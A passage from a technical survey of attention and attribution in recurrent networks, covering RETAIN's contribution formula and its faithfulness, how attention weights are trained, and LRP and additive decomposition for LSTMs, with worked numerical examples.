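Write Eₖ for the column of E that belongs to code k, and xⱼₖ for the entry of that code in visit j. Since vⱼ is the sum of xⱼₖ Eₖ over all codes, the output becomes

output = b + Σⱼ Σₖ ωⱼₖ

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ · [θ · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] · xⱼₖ

Here ωⱼₖ is the contribution of code k in visit j. If the network predicts many diagnoses at once, a matrix replaces θ and each code has a separate contribution to each diagnosis.

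To see how the parts combine, suppose that a network has a one-dimensional embedding, the output weight θ is 2, b is 0, and each of two visits records one code.

| Visit | Visit weight α | Coordinate weight β | Code embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.8 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = −0.08 |

The output is 0.28, or a probability of 57%. Visit 2 has four times the visit weight of visit 1, but its contribution is less than a quarter as large and pushes the prediction in the opposite direction. Looking for the largest α is therefore an unreliable way to find the influential visits, even in a network with a contribution formula, although Choi and colleagues write that this is all one needs to do. Adding up the contributions of a visit's codes is a better guide.

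If the attention weights are held fixed, RETAIN's output is a linear function of the inputs. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and leave-one-out would then all give each input the same contribution as RETAIN's formula, which takes very little computation. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) timed several methods on batches of 200 intensive-care records. RETAIN's scores took 0.45 seconds and integrated gradients took 126 seconds.

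### Predicting heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, a health system in California. The full dataset covered 263,683 patients and 14.4 million visits, with about three codes per visit. For the heart-failure experiment, they selected 3,884 patients who developed the disease and 28,903 matched patients who had not. Each network received the codes from the 18 months before diagnosis, or before the same date for the matched patients.

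The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Input or source of the attention weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Total count of each code | 0.7900 |
| Feed-forward network | Total count of each code | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network | Visits in order, no attention | 0.8706 |
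| Recurrent network with attention | Visit weights from a feed-forward network | 0.8624 |
| Recurrent network with attention | Visit weights from a backward recurrent network | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | Visit and coordinate weights from backward recurrent networks | 0.8705 |

The last four results are too close to rank, since each has a standard deviation of about 0.008. RETAIN's simple path from input to output therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task. RETAIN did slightly worse than the plain recurrent network at predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. On average, its top ten predictions included 67.7% of the actual diagnoses, against 69.1% for the plain network.

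If RETAIN used the same attention weights for every visit and every patient, each code would have a fixed coefficient, much as in the logistic regression. RETAIN's large advantage over logistic regression in the table must therefore come mainly from weights that change with the record. The contribution formula treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out these changes.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the formula with one patient from the test data. The patient had several visits for skin problems, including the removal of a growth, and later developed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN estimated a 24.7% risk of heart failure. The codes for heart problems from recent visits contributed most to this estimate, while those for skin problems contributed little.

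A doctor would expect this pattern, so the contributions are plausible. The case study doesn't test whether they are faithful, because Choi and colleagues did not delete codes and compare the change in risk with the contributions. Even if they had, one patient would be too few to show how often the contributions match the changes in risk.

### What the formula holds fixed

Choi and colleagues state that they keep α and β fixed "as the attention of doctors" when they calculate contributions. But deleting a code changes the input to the recurrent networks, which then produce different weights, so a code's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it.

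A code's contribution and its effect on the output can have opposite signs, as in the earlier three-step example. In RETAIN, this can happen even if the visit weights don't change. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that visit 1 records heart valve disease and visit 2 records an irregular heartbeat. The irregular heartbeat contributes −0.08, so deleting it with fixed weights would raise the output from 0.28 to 0.36. However, the network calculates the coordinate weight for visit 1 after reading visit 2. Suppose that without the irregular heartbeat this weight falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while the visit weights stay the same. The output is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.12, so deleting the code lowers the output by 0.16 even though its contribution was negative.

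In general,

effect of a code = its contribution + Σ (contribution of each other code before deletion − contribution after)

In the example this is −0.08 + (0.36 − 0.12) = 0.16. The sum over the other codes may be small in a real network, but nothing in RETAIN's design or training keeps it small.

A case study by Choi and colleagues shows that changes in the attention weights, α and β, can have a large effect on RETAIN's prediction. They reversed the order of a patient's visits, and the estimated risk dropped from 24.7% to 9.0%. The codes and their embeddings were unchanged, so the sum would have been the same if each visit had kept its weights. The whole drop therefore came from changes in α and β. Choi and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that RETAIN uses the order of events. But the formula doesn't give order a contribution of its own, so a user looking at the contributions would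 see only that the heart codes counted for less.

In another variation, they added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the later visits. The drugs had negative contributions, and the risk fell to 21.7%. The positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit also fell. The drugs thus affected the prediction partly through the contributions of other codes. (Choi and colleagues suggest that the result shows the benefit of taking proper medication, but it shows only how the network responds to the codes.)

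The formula can miss the effect of visit dates in the same way. In an extended version, the recurrent networks also received the time since the first visit, which raised the AUC by 0.003. The networks used this time only to calculate the weights, so it influenced predictions but the formula gave it no contribution.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, make a more general argument about models of the form

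f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) xᵢ

where each coefficient sᵢ(x) may depend on the whole input. They argue that without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. It is easy to see why. Whenever x₁ is not zero, one can write any function in this form by setting s₁(x) = f(x)/x₁ and all the other coefficients to zero. The terms add up exactly, but x₁ gets all the credit even if the function ignores it. RETAIN's coefficients are much less free than this, because its weights have limited ranges and every visit shares E and θ. Still, the fact that the contributions add up to the output is not evidence that they are faithful.

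Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's remedy is to make the coefficients change slowly around each input. In the simplest case, they add a penalty to the training objective for the difference between the coefficients and the true gradient:

‖∇f(x) − s(x)‖

If the penalty is near zero, the coefficients correctly describe the effect of small changes in the input. RETAIN's training has no such penalty. Even with one, the guarantee would cover only small changes, but deleting a medical code changes its input from 1 to 0.

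### Forecasting blood glucose

De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose 30 minutes ahead for 12 people with diabetes, six with type 1 and six with type 2. The inputs were three hours of glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses. The forecast is a glucose level rather than a probability, so the network needs no σ and the contributions add up directly to the (rescaled) forecast.

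De Bois and colleagues saw no benefit from reading backwards and had the recurrent networks read forwards. They kept the name RETAIN, although it stands for "reverse time attention". Their result is compatible with the technical reason Choi and colleagues gave for reading backwards, because the glucose network makes one forecast from each three-hour window and can recalculate all its weights for the next window.

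RETAIN's typical error was 19.5 mg/dL for the patients with type 2 diabetes and 20.3 for those with type 1. An ordinary LSTM had errors of 19.3 and 19.7, and a convolutional network, the most accurate model, had 18.5 and 19.3. The best decision-tree models had 22.0 and 21.4. As with heart failure, the simple output path reduced accuracy only slightly.

To summarise many forecasts, De Bois and colleagues divided the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of all the absolute values, so that positive and negative contributions from the same variable would not cancel out in the average. In the two-visit example, this gives 82% for visit 1 and 18% for visit 2. These percentages show the relative size of each term's contribution but not its sign.

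Carbohydrates and insulin stopped contributing after about 40 minutes, and glucose readings after about an hour. When a patient ate or took insulin, the glucose reading at that moment contributed almost nothing, while the one just before it contributed a lot. De Bois and colleagues infer that the network accounts for the patient's condition before the event.

De Bois and colleagues also conclude that RETAIN does not use values more than an hour old, which does not follow from the formula. By the time the recurrent networks reach the latest reading, they have processed all three hours. An old reading could therefore change the weights on the latest one, and so the forecast, even if its own contribution were zero. The researchers' other models did benefit from longer histories, and they suggest that RETAIN may be unable to use these efficiently. They may be right, but establishing this would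 require changing the old readings and checking whether the forecast changed.

### Tests against saliency methods

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested RETAIN's scores on data where the important observations are known. In their simplest dataset, the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three series, so a good explanation should highlight that spike. They measured how often a method scored an important observation above an unimportant one. RETAIN did so 25% of the time, worse than chance, while the other methods, including integrated gradients, did so 93% to 97% of the time.

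Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the methods on intensive-care records, where the correct explanation is unknown. They replaced each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations with the preceding values. A larger loss of accuracy suggests a better explanation. The AUC for predicting death fell by 0.032 with RETAIN's scores, 0.056 with integrated gradients and 0.133 with FIT, their own method.

A later test gave a similar ranking. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) used series in which a hidden state determines which of two variables sets the label at each step, while a third variable is irrelevant. Precision is the share of highlighted inputs that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that are highlighted. Averaged over different cut-offs, RETAIN had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.33, the lowest recall of ten methods. Integrated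 gradients had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.45.

These results count against RETAIN as a tool for finding important inputs, but they are weaker evidence that its contributions are unfaithful. RETAIN's scores can be computed only for a RETAIN network, whereas the saliency methods explained a standard recurrent network. As in the synthetic test of the TFT, accurate scores could also differ from the expected answer if the network had not learned the intended pattern. A fairer test would apply integrated gradients and the contribution formula to the same trained RETAIN network and delete the inputs that each ranks highest.

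The most recent direct evaluation relies on visual inspection. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 methods to the prediction of circulatory failure from a week of measurements taken every five minutes. In the heatmaps for two patients, RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time but covered a narrow range, and they were high mostly after the failure began. Yadav and Subbian count the high scores after onset as a fault because they violate causal constraints. Such scores do little to help find what led to the failure, but they aren't evidence that the network relied on something else. Yadav and Subbian also point out that RETAIN was designed for separate hospital visits, not a continuous recording. The saliency methods also had faults. Maps from integrated gradients changed sharply between two readings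 five minutes apart, and maps from removing single measurements resembled random noise.

Jimeng Sun, one of RETAIN's designers, later worked on a broader comparison, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It tested six explanation methods by removing inputs from hospital records, though RETAIN was not among the models. Integrated gradients did better than random highlighting in all nine combinations of model and task. A method that multiplies attention weights by gradients did better than integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where both applied, and was about 15 times faster. Like RETAIN's formula, it combines the attention weights with information about how the output responds.

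### Successors that give up the exact sum

Developers also use RETAIN as part of larger systems. *RePrompT* passes RETAIN's summary of a patient's record to a language model, and *RASPER* (2026) uses the weighted sum as a representation of the patient. But the contribution formula requires a linear output layer directly after the context vector. If a language model processes the vector instead, the contributions no longer add up to the prediction, even with fixed weights.

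Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, accept a similar loss to model interactions between variables. They object that RETAIN treats medical events largely as independent contributors to the prediction. RETAIN does let events interact through the attention weights, but its contributions don't show which event changed the weight on another. Li and Padman keep weights over time and over embedding coordinates, and add Transformer layers that combine information from different visits. Their network predicted kidney failure with an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.930 for RETAIN, and deaths in intensive care with an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.944 for RETAIN.

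Li and Padman score each input by multiplying the two kinds of weight by the embedding and the input value, much as RETAIN does. This calculation omits the Transformer and output layers, so the scores do not add up exactly to the output, but they still did well in a deletion test. On the kidney data, masking the highest-ranked variable changed the output by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.21 for a variable in the middle of the ranking and 0.11 for one near the bottom. Li and Padman did not run the same test on RETAIN, whose contributions do add up exactly.

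## How the attention weights are trained

A classifier is trained on inputs and their correct answers. A film review comes with the label "negative", but nothing in the data indicates that the word "waste" in the review deserves more attention than "fifteen". Training changes the attention weights only where a change would improve the predictions. Whether informative inputs end up with large weights depends on the error signal that reaches the attention layer.

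### The gradient of an attention score

Training lowers a loss L, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Each training step calculates the derivative of L with respect to every parameter and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces L. The attention layer's parameters affect L only through the scores eₜ, so their derivatives can be calculated from ∂L/∂eₜ.

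Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the context vector c. Since c is the sum of the terms αₖhₖ, the slope for an attention weight is

∂L/∂αₖ = g · hₖ

Raising the score eₜ raises the weight αₜ and lowers all the others. For the softmax,

∂αₜ/∂eₜ = αₜ(1 − αₜ), and ∂αₖ/∂eₜ = −αₖαₜ for every other step k

Combining these gives

∂L/∂eₜ = αₜ (g · hₜ) − αₜ Σₖ αₖ (g · hₖ) = αₜ g · (hₜ − c)

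Training raises the score when this slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula for Transformers. The formula relies only on the softmax and the weighted sum, so it holds whatever kind of network produced the hidden states.

For a yes-or-no classifier, g = (ŷ − y)θ, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The slope is then

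∂L/∂eₜ = αₜ (ŷ − y)(θ · hₜ − θ · c)

The last factor is the step's push minus the attention-weighted average push. In the earlier three-step example, this average was 0.37 and the network gave "positive" a probability of 59%.

| Step | Attention weight | Push | Slope if the label is positive | Slope if the label is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.077 | −0.112 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.133 | 0.193 |
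| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.056 | −0.081 |

If the label is positive, the score of step 2 rises and the other two fall. Moving each score by the full amount of its slope would change the weights to 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10 and raise the output from 0.37 to 0.44. (Real training cannot move the scores independently, since every step shares the parameters v and W.)

If the label is negative, training raises the score of step 1 even though step 1 pushes the prediction slightly toward positive. The current attention-weighted average of the steps pushes it more strongly in that direction, so shifting weight to step 1 lowers the loss. A step can therefore gain attention without being evidence for the correct answer, as long as it is more useful than the average.

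The factor αₜ makes the attention weight of a step change slowly when that weight is very small. The factor ŷ − y shrinks the updates as the prediction approaches the label, whatever the weights are at that point.

### Hidden states with similar pushes

Suppose a sequence has two steps, each with a weight of 0.5, and a positive label. If the pushes are 2 and 0, the output is 1 and the slopes are −0.134 and 0.134. If the pushes are 1.01 and 0.99, the output and prediction are the same, but the slopes are 100 times smaller. If the pushes were equal, the slopes would be zero.

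When the hidden states are nearly alike, the scores therefore get almost no training signal from the example, and the weights depend mostly on the random starting values and the other training examples. The resulting heatmap is not always misleading, because the additive formula gives identical hidden states identical scores. The problem is worse when two hidden states differ only in ways the output layer ignores. They push the output equally, so training does not correct their weights, but their scores can be far apart. The heatmap would then show much more weight on one word than the other, although this difference does not affect the prediction.

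In a BiLSTM, information from an important word can spread to many hidden states and give them similar effects on the prediction. This is one reason why two training runs can produce different attention weights, and why some researchers add training objectives that keep the hidden states distinct.

### How attention finds informative words

In simple enough data, the error signal reliably trains attention to focus on the words that determine the label. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, analysed sentences in which one topic word determines the label and the rest are random filler. Their network has no recurrent layer and applies attention directly to word embeddings. They proved that, with a fixed linear output layer, training drives the loss towards zero and the attention towards the topic word in every sentence.

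The proof depends on a feedback loop between a word's embedding and its attention score. A topic word always appears with the same label, so training keeps moving its embedding in the same direction. As the embedding grows, the word pushes the output toward that label more than average, and its score rises. The higher score gives the word a larger attention weight, which passes more of the error signal back to the embedding and makes it grow faster. When Lu and colleagues froze either the scores or the embeddings, training took longer.

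In Lu and colleagues' film-review data, "best" appeared in 128 training sentences, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" appeared in only 36, all positive. The network initially gave more weight to "best" because frequent words get more updates. Later in training, "powerful" overtook "best" and the score of "best" fell, so attention can depend on when training stops.

Lu and colleagues also found that attention was weaker when the layers after it were more flexible. More flexible layers can correct more of the error, which leaves less for the attention layer to correct.

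*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to a network whose embeddings start out random. After a single training step, each embedding reflects how much more often its word occurs with one label than with the other. Further training of the attention then selects the words that predict the label, though it may also select some irrelevant ones unless the data meet an extra condition. The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one word that predicts its label. In experiments on IMDB and Yelp reviews, which do not satisfy this assumption, words more strongly associated with either label still tended to get higher scores. The theory covers only word frequencies, so it cannot explain what the network learns about phrases such as "not funny".

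The evidence for recurrent networks is mostly experimental. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) propose in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* that LSTM networks learn in two stages. In the first, while the attention weights are still roughly equal, the network learns which words go with which answers. In the second, attention moves to the words the network already associates with the correct answer.

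To test this, they trained networks with the attention weights frozen at equal values. For each hidden state, they calculated the probability the network would give the correct answer if that state had all the attention. They then compared these probabilities with the attention weights of a normally trained network. In 53% of IMDB film reviews, the word with the highest attention weight was in the top 5% by this probability, compared with 5% expected by chance. The figure was 65% for newsgroup posts but only 20% for single sentences about films, where 8% would be expected by chance.

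The result supports the two-stage account because the frozen networks had learned much of what later guides attention without help from attention. Snell and colleagues found similar agreement between the probabilities and gradient-based saliency scores. They suggest this is why attention and saliency often give the same words high scores, even though the training objective does not reward agreement. But the account is only approximate, because in almost half of the IMDB reviews the word with the most attention was outside the top 5%.

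### When attention settles elsewhere

Snell and colleagues also constructed a case in which the key information moves away from its original position during training. Each input was a sequence of 40 numbers, labeled positive if it contained the number 1. They again kept the attention weights equal. Early in training, the hidden state at the 1 gave the strongest evidence for a positive label. After long training, the last hidden state did, and the state at the 1 gave no more evidence than the average state. If they had then begun training the attention weights, the formula would have moved weight to the last position, whatever number was there.

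Attention can also fail to learn at all. Snell and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of 40 words. When every sequence contained the same 40 words in a different order, each input word occurred equally often with each output word. The network therefore had no associations to learn in the first stage, and some training runs failed. When the 40 words came from a vocabulary of 60, every run succeeded.

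Even the best possible weights need not be highest on the hidden states that point to the correct answer. Snell and colleagues give an example with three classes, A, B and C, where A is correct. One hidden state is neutral and gives A a probability of one third on its own. A second strongly favours C over B, and a third strongly favours B over C, so each alone gives A less than 1%. Averaging the second and third states cancels the difference between B and C and leaves both less likely than A, which gets a probability of about 86%. The best weights are therefore 0.5 on each of these two misleading states and 0 on the neutral one. Snell and colleagues consider such cases rare in real data.

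Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, varied the number by which a network divides its attention scores before the softmax. They compared each word's score with how strongly the word was associated with a label. With a divisor of 10, words associated with either label generally scored higher than neutral words in a network that applied attention directly to word embeddings. With a divisor of 100, positive words scored lower than neutral ones on single sentences about films. Accuracy hardly changed (82.2% and 81.2%), because the larger divisor made the weights almost equal and the network could classify a sentence by averaging its words' contributions.

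At the other extreme, a divisor of 0.001 magnifies small differences in score so much that nearly all the weight can go to one position. The embedding network's accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to guessing, but a version with an LSTM still had 79.8%. On IMDB reviews the figures were 55.5% and 87.7%. Sun and Lu do not examine this contrast, but the LSTM version can probably predict well from a badly chosen position because its hidden state there can carry information from the rest of the text. If so, good accuracy is not evidence that the words with the most attention weight are the important ones.

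Attention weights can also mislead when the scores are sensible. Sun and Lu's network had learned a low score for "progress", but it gave that word the most weight in the fragment "is this progress" because the scores for "is" and "this" were even lower.

### Hard attention

Ordinary (soft) attention mixes all the hidden states, while hard attention passes only one of them to the output layer. During training, the network draws that state at random, using the attention weights as probabilities. The random draw isn't differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation can't compute a gradient through it. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) describes the standard solution, which is to estimate the gradient from samples, as in reinforcement learning. The best-known estimator of this kind is REINFORCE.

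If ℓₜ is the loss when the network uses only step t, the loss for hard attention is the average Σₜ αₜℓₜ. Its slope has the same form as before:

∂L/∂eₜ = αₜ (ℓₜ − average loss)

In the three-step example with a positive label, the losses are 0.64, 0.13 and 1.31. The slope for step 2 is −0.096, so its score should rise. REINFORCE replaces this exact value with an estimate from the sampled step z:

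estimate = ℓ_z × (1 − αₜ) if z = t, and −ℓ_z × αₜ otherwise

The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong for a single draw. If the network draws step 2, the estimate for that step is 0.10, so training lowers its score even though it is the most useful step. Developers usually subtract a typical loss from ℓ_z to reduce this noise.

The Gumbel-softmax avoids the estimate by adding random noise to the scores and then applying a softmax sharp enough to put nearly all the weight on one step, while keeping a usable gradient. Differentiable binary masks instead give each input its own switch, which can be fully on or off. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (Correia and Colombini, 2021) describes a compromise called local attention, in which the network predicts one position and uses soft attention within a window around it.

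Hard attention guarantees that the unselected hidden states do not reach the output layer. In a recurrent network, the unselected words may still affect the output, because the selected state may contain information from them. Applying a binary mask to the words before the LSTM reads them prevents this, although the part of the network that chooses the mask may have read every word.

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) compared soft and hard attention on tasks where the relevant part of the input is known. In most of these tasks, the input was a set of small pictures, only one of which determined the label. They also used HateXplain, a collection of online posts in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. The networks for the pictures and the posts were not recurrent.

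| Task | Soft attention | Hard attention | Soft, then hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pictures, 3 classes | 37.1 / 75.3 | 37.8 / 63.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 |
| 20 pictures, 3 classes | 23.8 / 65.2 | 1.9 / 42.1 | 38.2 / 66.0 |
| 20 pictures, many classes | 67.0 / 72.2 | 1.7 / 8.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 |
| HateXplain posts | 4.6 / 51.6 | 2.7 / 54.3 | 21.6 / 54.6 |

*Percentage of cases with both a confident correct prediction and at least 0.8 of the attention on the relevant part / accuracy in %.*

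Soft attention often gave correct predictions with only moderate weight on the relevant picture. Vashisht and Ramaswamy explain that the classifier can learn to recognise a relevant picture even when it is mixed with others. The loss then approaches zero, so training stops improving the weights. Hard attention cannot reach a low loss this way, because every draw of an irrelevant picture adds to the loss. But it learns slowly at first, because most early draws are irrelevant and give the classifier little to learn from.

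Training with soft attention first and hard attention afterwards combined the advantages of both on three of the four tasks in the table, with little loss of accuracy. On the task with 20 pictures and many classes, it did not improve on soft attention. According to *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026), soft attention can also be sharpened by training the score-producing parameters faster than the others. That result also concerns networks without recurrence.

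### Sparse attention and entropy penalties

Sparsemax, the usual way to make attention sparse, finds the set of weights closest to the raw scores:

αₜ = max(0, eₜ − τ)

where τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0, τ is 0.95 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Small changes to these scores do not change the sparsemax weights at all, so this example gives the attention layer no error signal, even though step 2 would be far more useful than step 1. Other examples can still correct the scores through the shared parameters.

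Meister and colleagues also tested whether sparse attention leads to a small set of important words, and found that gradient-based importance remained spread over many words however sparse the attention was. They also conclude from correlations of −0.675 to −0.935 in BiLSTMs that sparser attention spread importance more widely. This is puzzling, because the parameter they correlate with the spread increases with sparsity, so a negative correlation should mean that importance became more concentrated. The stronger evidence in their case against sparse attention is that importance stayed widely spread and that the match between attention weights and word importance was weaker. They also cite a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparsity helped on a different measure of explanation quality.

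More recent work on sparsity mostly concerns Transformers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that penalises attention links in a trained language model while holding its original loss steady. The model then uses far fewer links for a task, which makes the computation easier to trace. The paper warns against treating these simpler circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

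*SEA-Net*, by Rehman and Mondal (2026), selects the strongest evidence for each class in a time series. Its encoder is convolutional, not recurrent. On web-traffic data with known relevant time steps, it scored 0.765 for ranking those steps, compared with 0.681 for MILLET, the network it builds on. The two networks differ in both their encoders and their selection rules, so this comparison doesn't show how much selecting fewer steps helps.

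An entropy penalty keeps the softmax but adds a term to the loss for spreading attention widely:

total loss = L + λH, where H = −Σₜ αₜ log αₜ

The slope of H with respect to a score is −αₜ(log αₜ + H), so the penalty raises the score of any step whose weight is above exp(−H) and lowers the rest. In the three-step example this threshold is 0.45, and only step 1 is above it. The slopes of H for the three steps are −0.312, 0.162 and 0.150. With a positive label and λ = 1, they outweigh the slopes of the prediction loss for steps 1 and 2, so training moves attention from step 2, the most useful step, to step 1, which contributes little. With λ = 0.1, the slopes of the prediction loss outweigh those of the penalty.

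The formula for H does not include the hidden states or the label. An entropy penalty can make a heatmap easier to read by amplifying existing differences between the attention weights. If the hidden states have similar effects on the prediction, those differences may be close to arbitrary, and the prediction loss will do little to counteract the penalty.

### Supervision by human rationales

Developers can also tell the network directly where to attend. Annotators highlight the words that justify each label, and these highlights, called rationales, become a target for the attention weights. If rₜ is 1 divided by the number of highlighted words for each highlighted word, and 0 for the others, a common form of the objective is

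total loss = L − λ Σₜ rₜ log αₜ

The slope of the added term is λ(αₜ − rₜ). The term raises a score until the weight matches the target, regardless of what the hidden state contains or how it affects the prediction. If an annotator highlights only step 1 in the example, the added slopes with λ = 1 are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Attention moves to step 1, even though step 1's push is only a twentieth of step 2's.

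Training the weights to match the words people highlighted makes the explanation more plausible almost by construction, because the weights then resemble what people chose. Soft attention leaves plenty of room for improvement. On HateXplain, it made a confident correct prediction and focused strongly on the highlighted words in under 5% of cases, partly because its predictions were often wrong.

Supervision may also make the weights more faithful, if the network learns to base its predictions on the highlighted words. But a BiLSTM can also satisfy the objective while carrying information from an unhighlighted word, such as a person's name, to the hidden state of a highlighted one. The heatmap would then show the highlighted word even though the prediction depended on the name. The weights could closely match human rationales in either case, so a high match can't be used to tell the two apart.

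Supervising a saliency map differs from supervising attention weights because the map is calculated from the network's response to its input. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers to keep their saliency maps inside outlines of the relevant object. The paper calls these maps "attention", but they come from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and the networks are not recurrent. On pictures of pets, one network's maps had an overlap score of 67.1 out of 100 with the outlines, against 2.5 when the training targets came from another AI model. The highlighted regions also had over 35% more influence on the prediction than with recent methods. An attention layer can meet its target by changing only its scores, whereas a Grad-CAM map changes only if the features change or the output responds to them differently.

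## How well saliency works in recurrent networks

Researchers often judge attention against saliency maps because these maps depend on how a network's output responds to its inputs. But recurrent networks are difficult for saliency methods. In an LSTM that predicts from its last hidden state, the signal from an early input must pass through every later step to reach the output, and the gates change it at each one.

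### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as an amount of relevance and passes it back through the network to the inputs. Where a unit adds up several terms, each term receives a share in proportion to its size. If unit j has the value sⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ and the relevance Rⱼ, the units that feed into it receive

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ aᵢ / sⱼ) Rⱼ

In practice, developers add a small number to sⱼ to avoid dividing by values near zero. An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance on unchanged. The relevance of the inputs adds up to the output, apart from what the constant terms and the small number absorb. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) calls this a conservation property.

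This rule doesn't cover an LSTM's gates, which multiply signals instead of adding them. For these products, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) proposed assigning all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

For example, suppose a memory cell has a value of 0.8 and a relevance of 1.6. Old content contributes 0.45 of the value (a forget gate of 0.9 times a previous value of 0.5), and new content contributes 0.35 (an input gate of 0.7 times a candidate value of 0.5). Dividing the relevance in the same proportions gives 0.9 to the old content, all of which goes to the previous memory cell, and 0.7 to the new content, all of which goes to the candidate value. Another rule divides relevance between the two factors in proportion to their values, which would give 0.41 of the 0.7 to the input gate and 0.29 to the candidate value.

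In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) defend giving all the relevance to the signal, arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. They also give a mathematical argument, based on the idea that LRP can be understood as crediting whatever would have to change to bring the relevance to zero. A gate computed with σ is never exactly zero, so the product of gate and signal can reach zero only if the signal does. They note that this argument is exact only if the signal does not pass through tanh, which standard LSTMs use.

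The rule has the same weakness as RETAIN's contribution formula, because both leave out effects on the multipliers. If a word only closed the forget gate and erased earlier praise, LRP would give it no relevance, even though deleting it would change the prediction. Real words usually affect the candidate values as well. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in phrases like "not good" that an LSTM classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. Since gates receive no relevance, the whole 2.5 must have come through the signals.

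### Additive decomposition

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, divide the output among the words by tracking how much of each hidden state survives to the end. They start from a general update rule,

hₜ = kₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + new contentₜ

where kₜ is the share of the previous hidden state that the network keeps. If w is the vector of output weights for a class and T is the last step, the score of word t is

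w · [(hₜ − kₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ kₜ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ k_T]

The difference in round brackets is what the word added, and the remaining factors are the shares that survived each later step.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate memory cell, follows the update rule exactly. In an LSTM, the rule holds for the memory cell but not for the hidden state. Du and colleagues therefore approximate the memory cell by hₜ / oₜ, which leaves out the tanh and gives kₜ = fₜ ⊙ oₜ / oₜ₋₁.

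Take a network with a one-dimensional hidden state and w = 2.

| Step | Hidden state | Share kept from the previous step | Score | Score if every share were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Both columns of scores add up to the output, 0.2, even though the last column leaves out forgetting. The scores add up to the output whatever shares are used, because everything counted at one step is subtracted at the next. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that the LSTM approximation is accurate.

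Du and colleagues also use the method to score phrases, which they say captures what single words miss, as in "not dislike". But in their formula, a phrase's score is exactly the sum of its words' scores. Word order still matters, because what "dislike" adds to the hidden state depends on whether "not" came before it.

The faithfulness test used 142 film reviews made up of two clauses joined by "but", and measured how far the predicted probability fell when the clause with the higher score was deleted. In the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 using the decomposition's scores, compared with 0.253 for integrated gradients and 0.199 for gradient times input. This supports using the decomposition for LSTMs, even though it is only approximate there. In the GRU, where the decomposition is exact, the fall was 0.311, only slightly more than the 0.301 for gradient times input.

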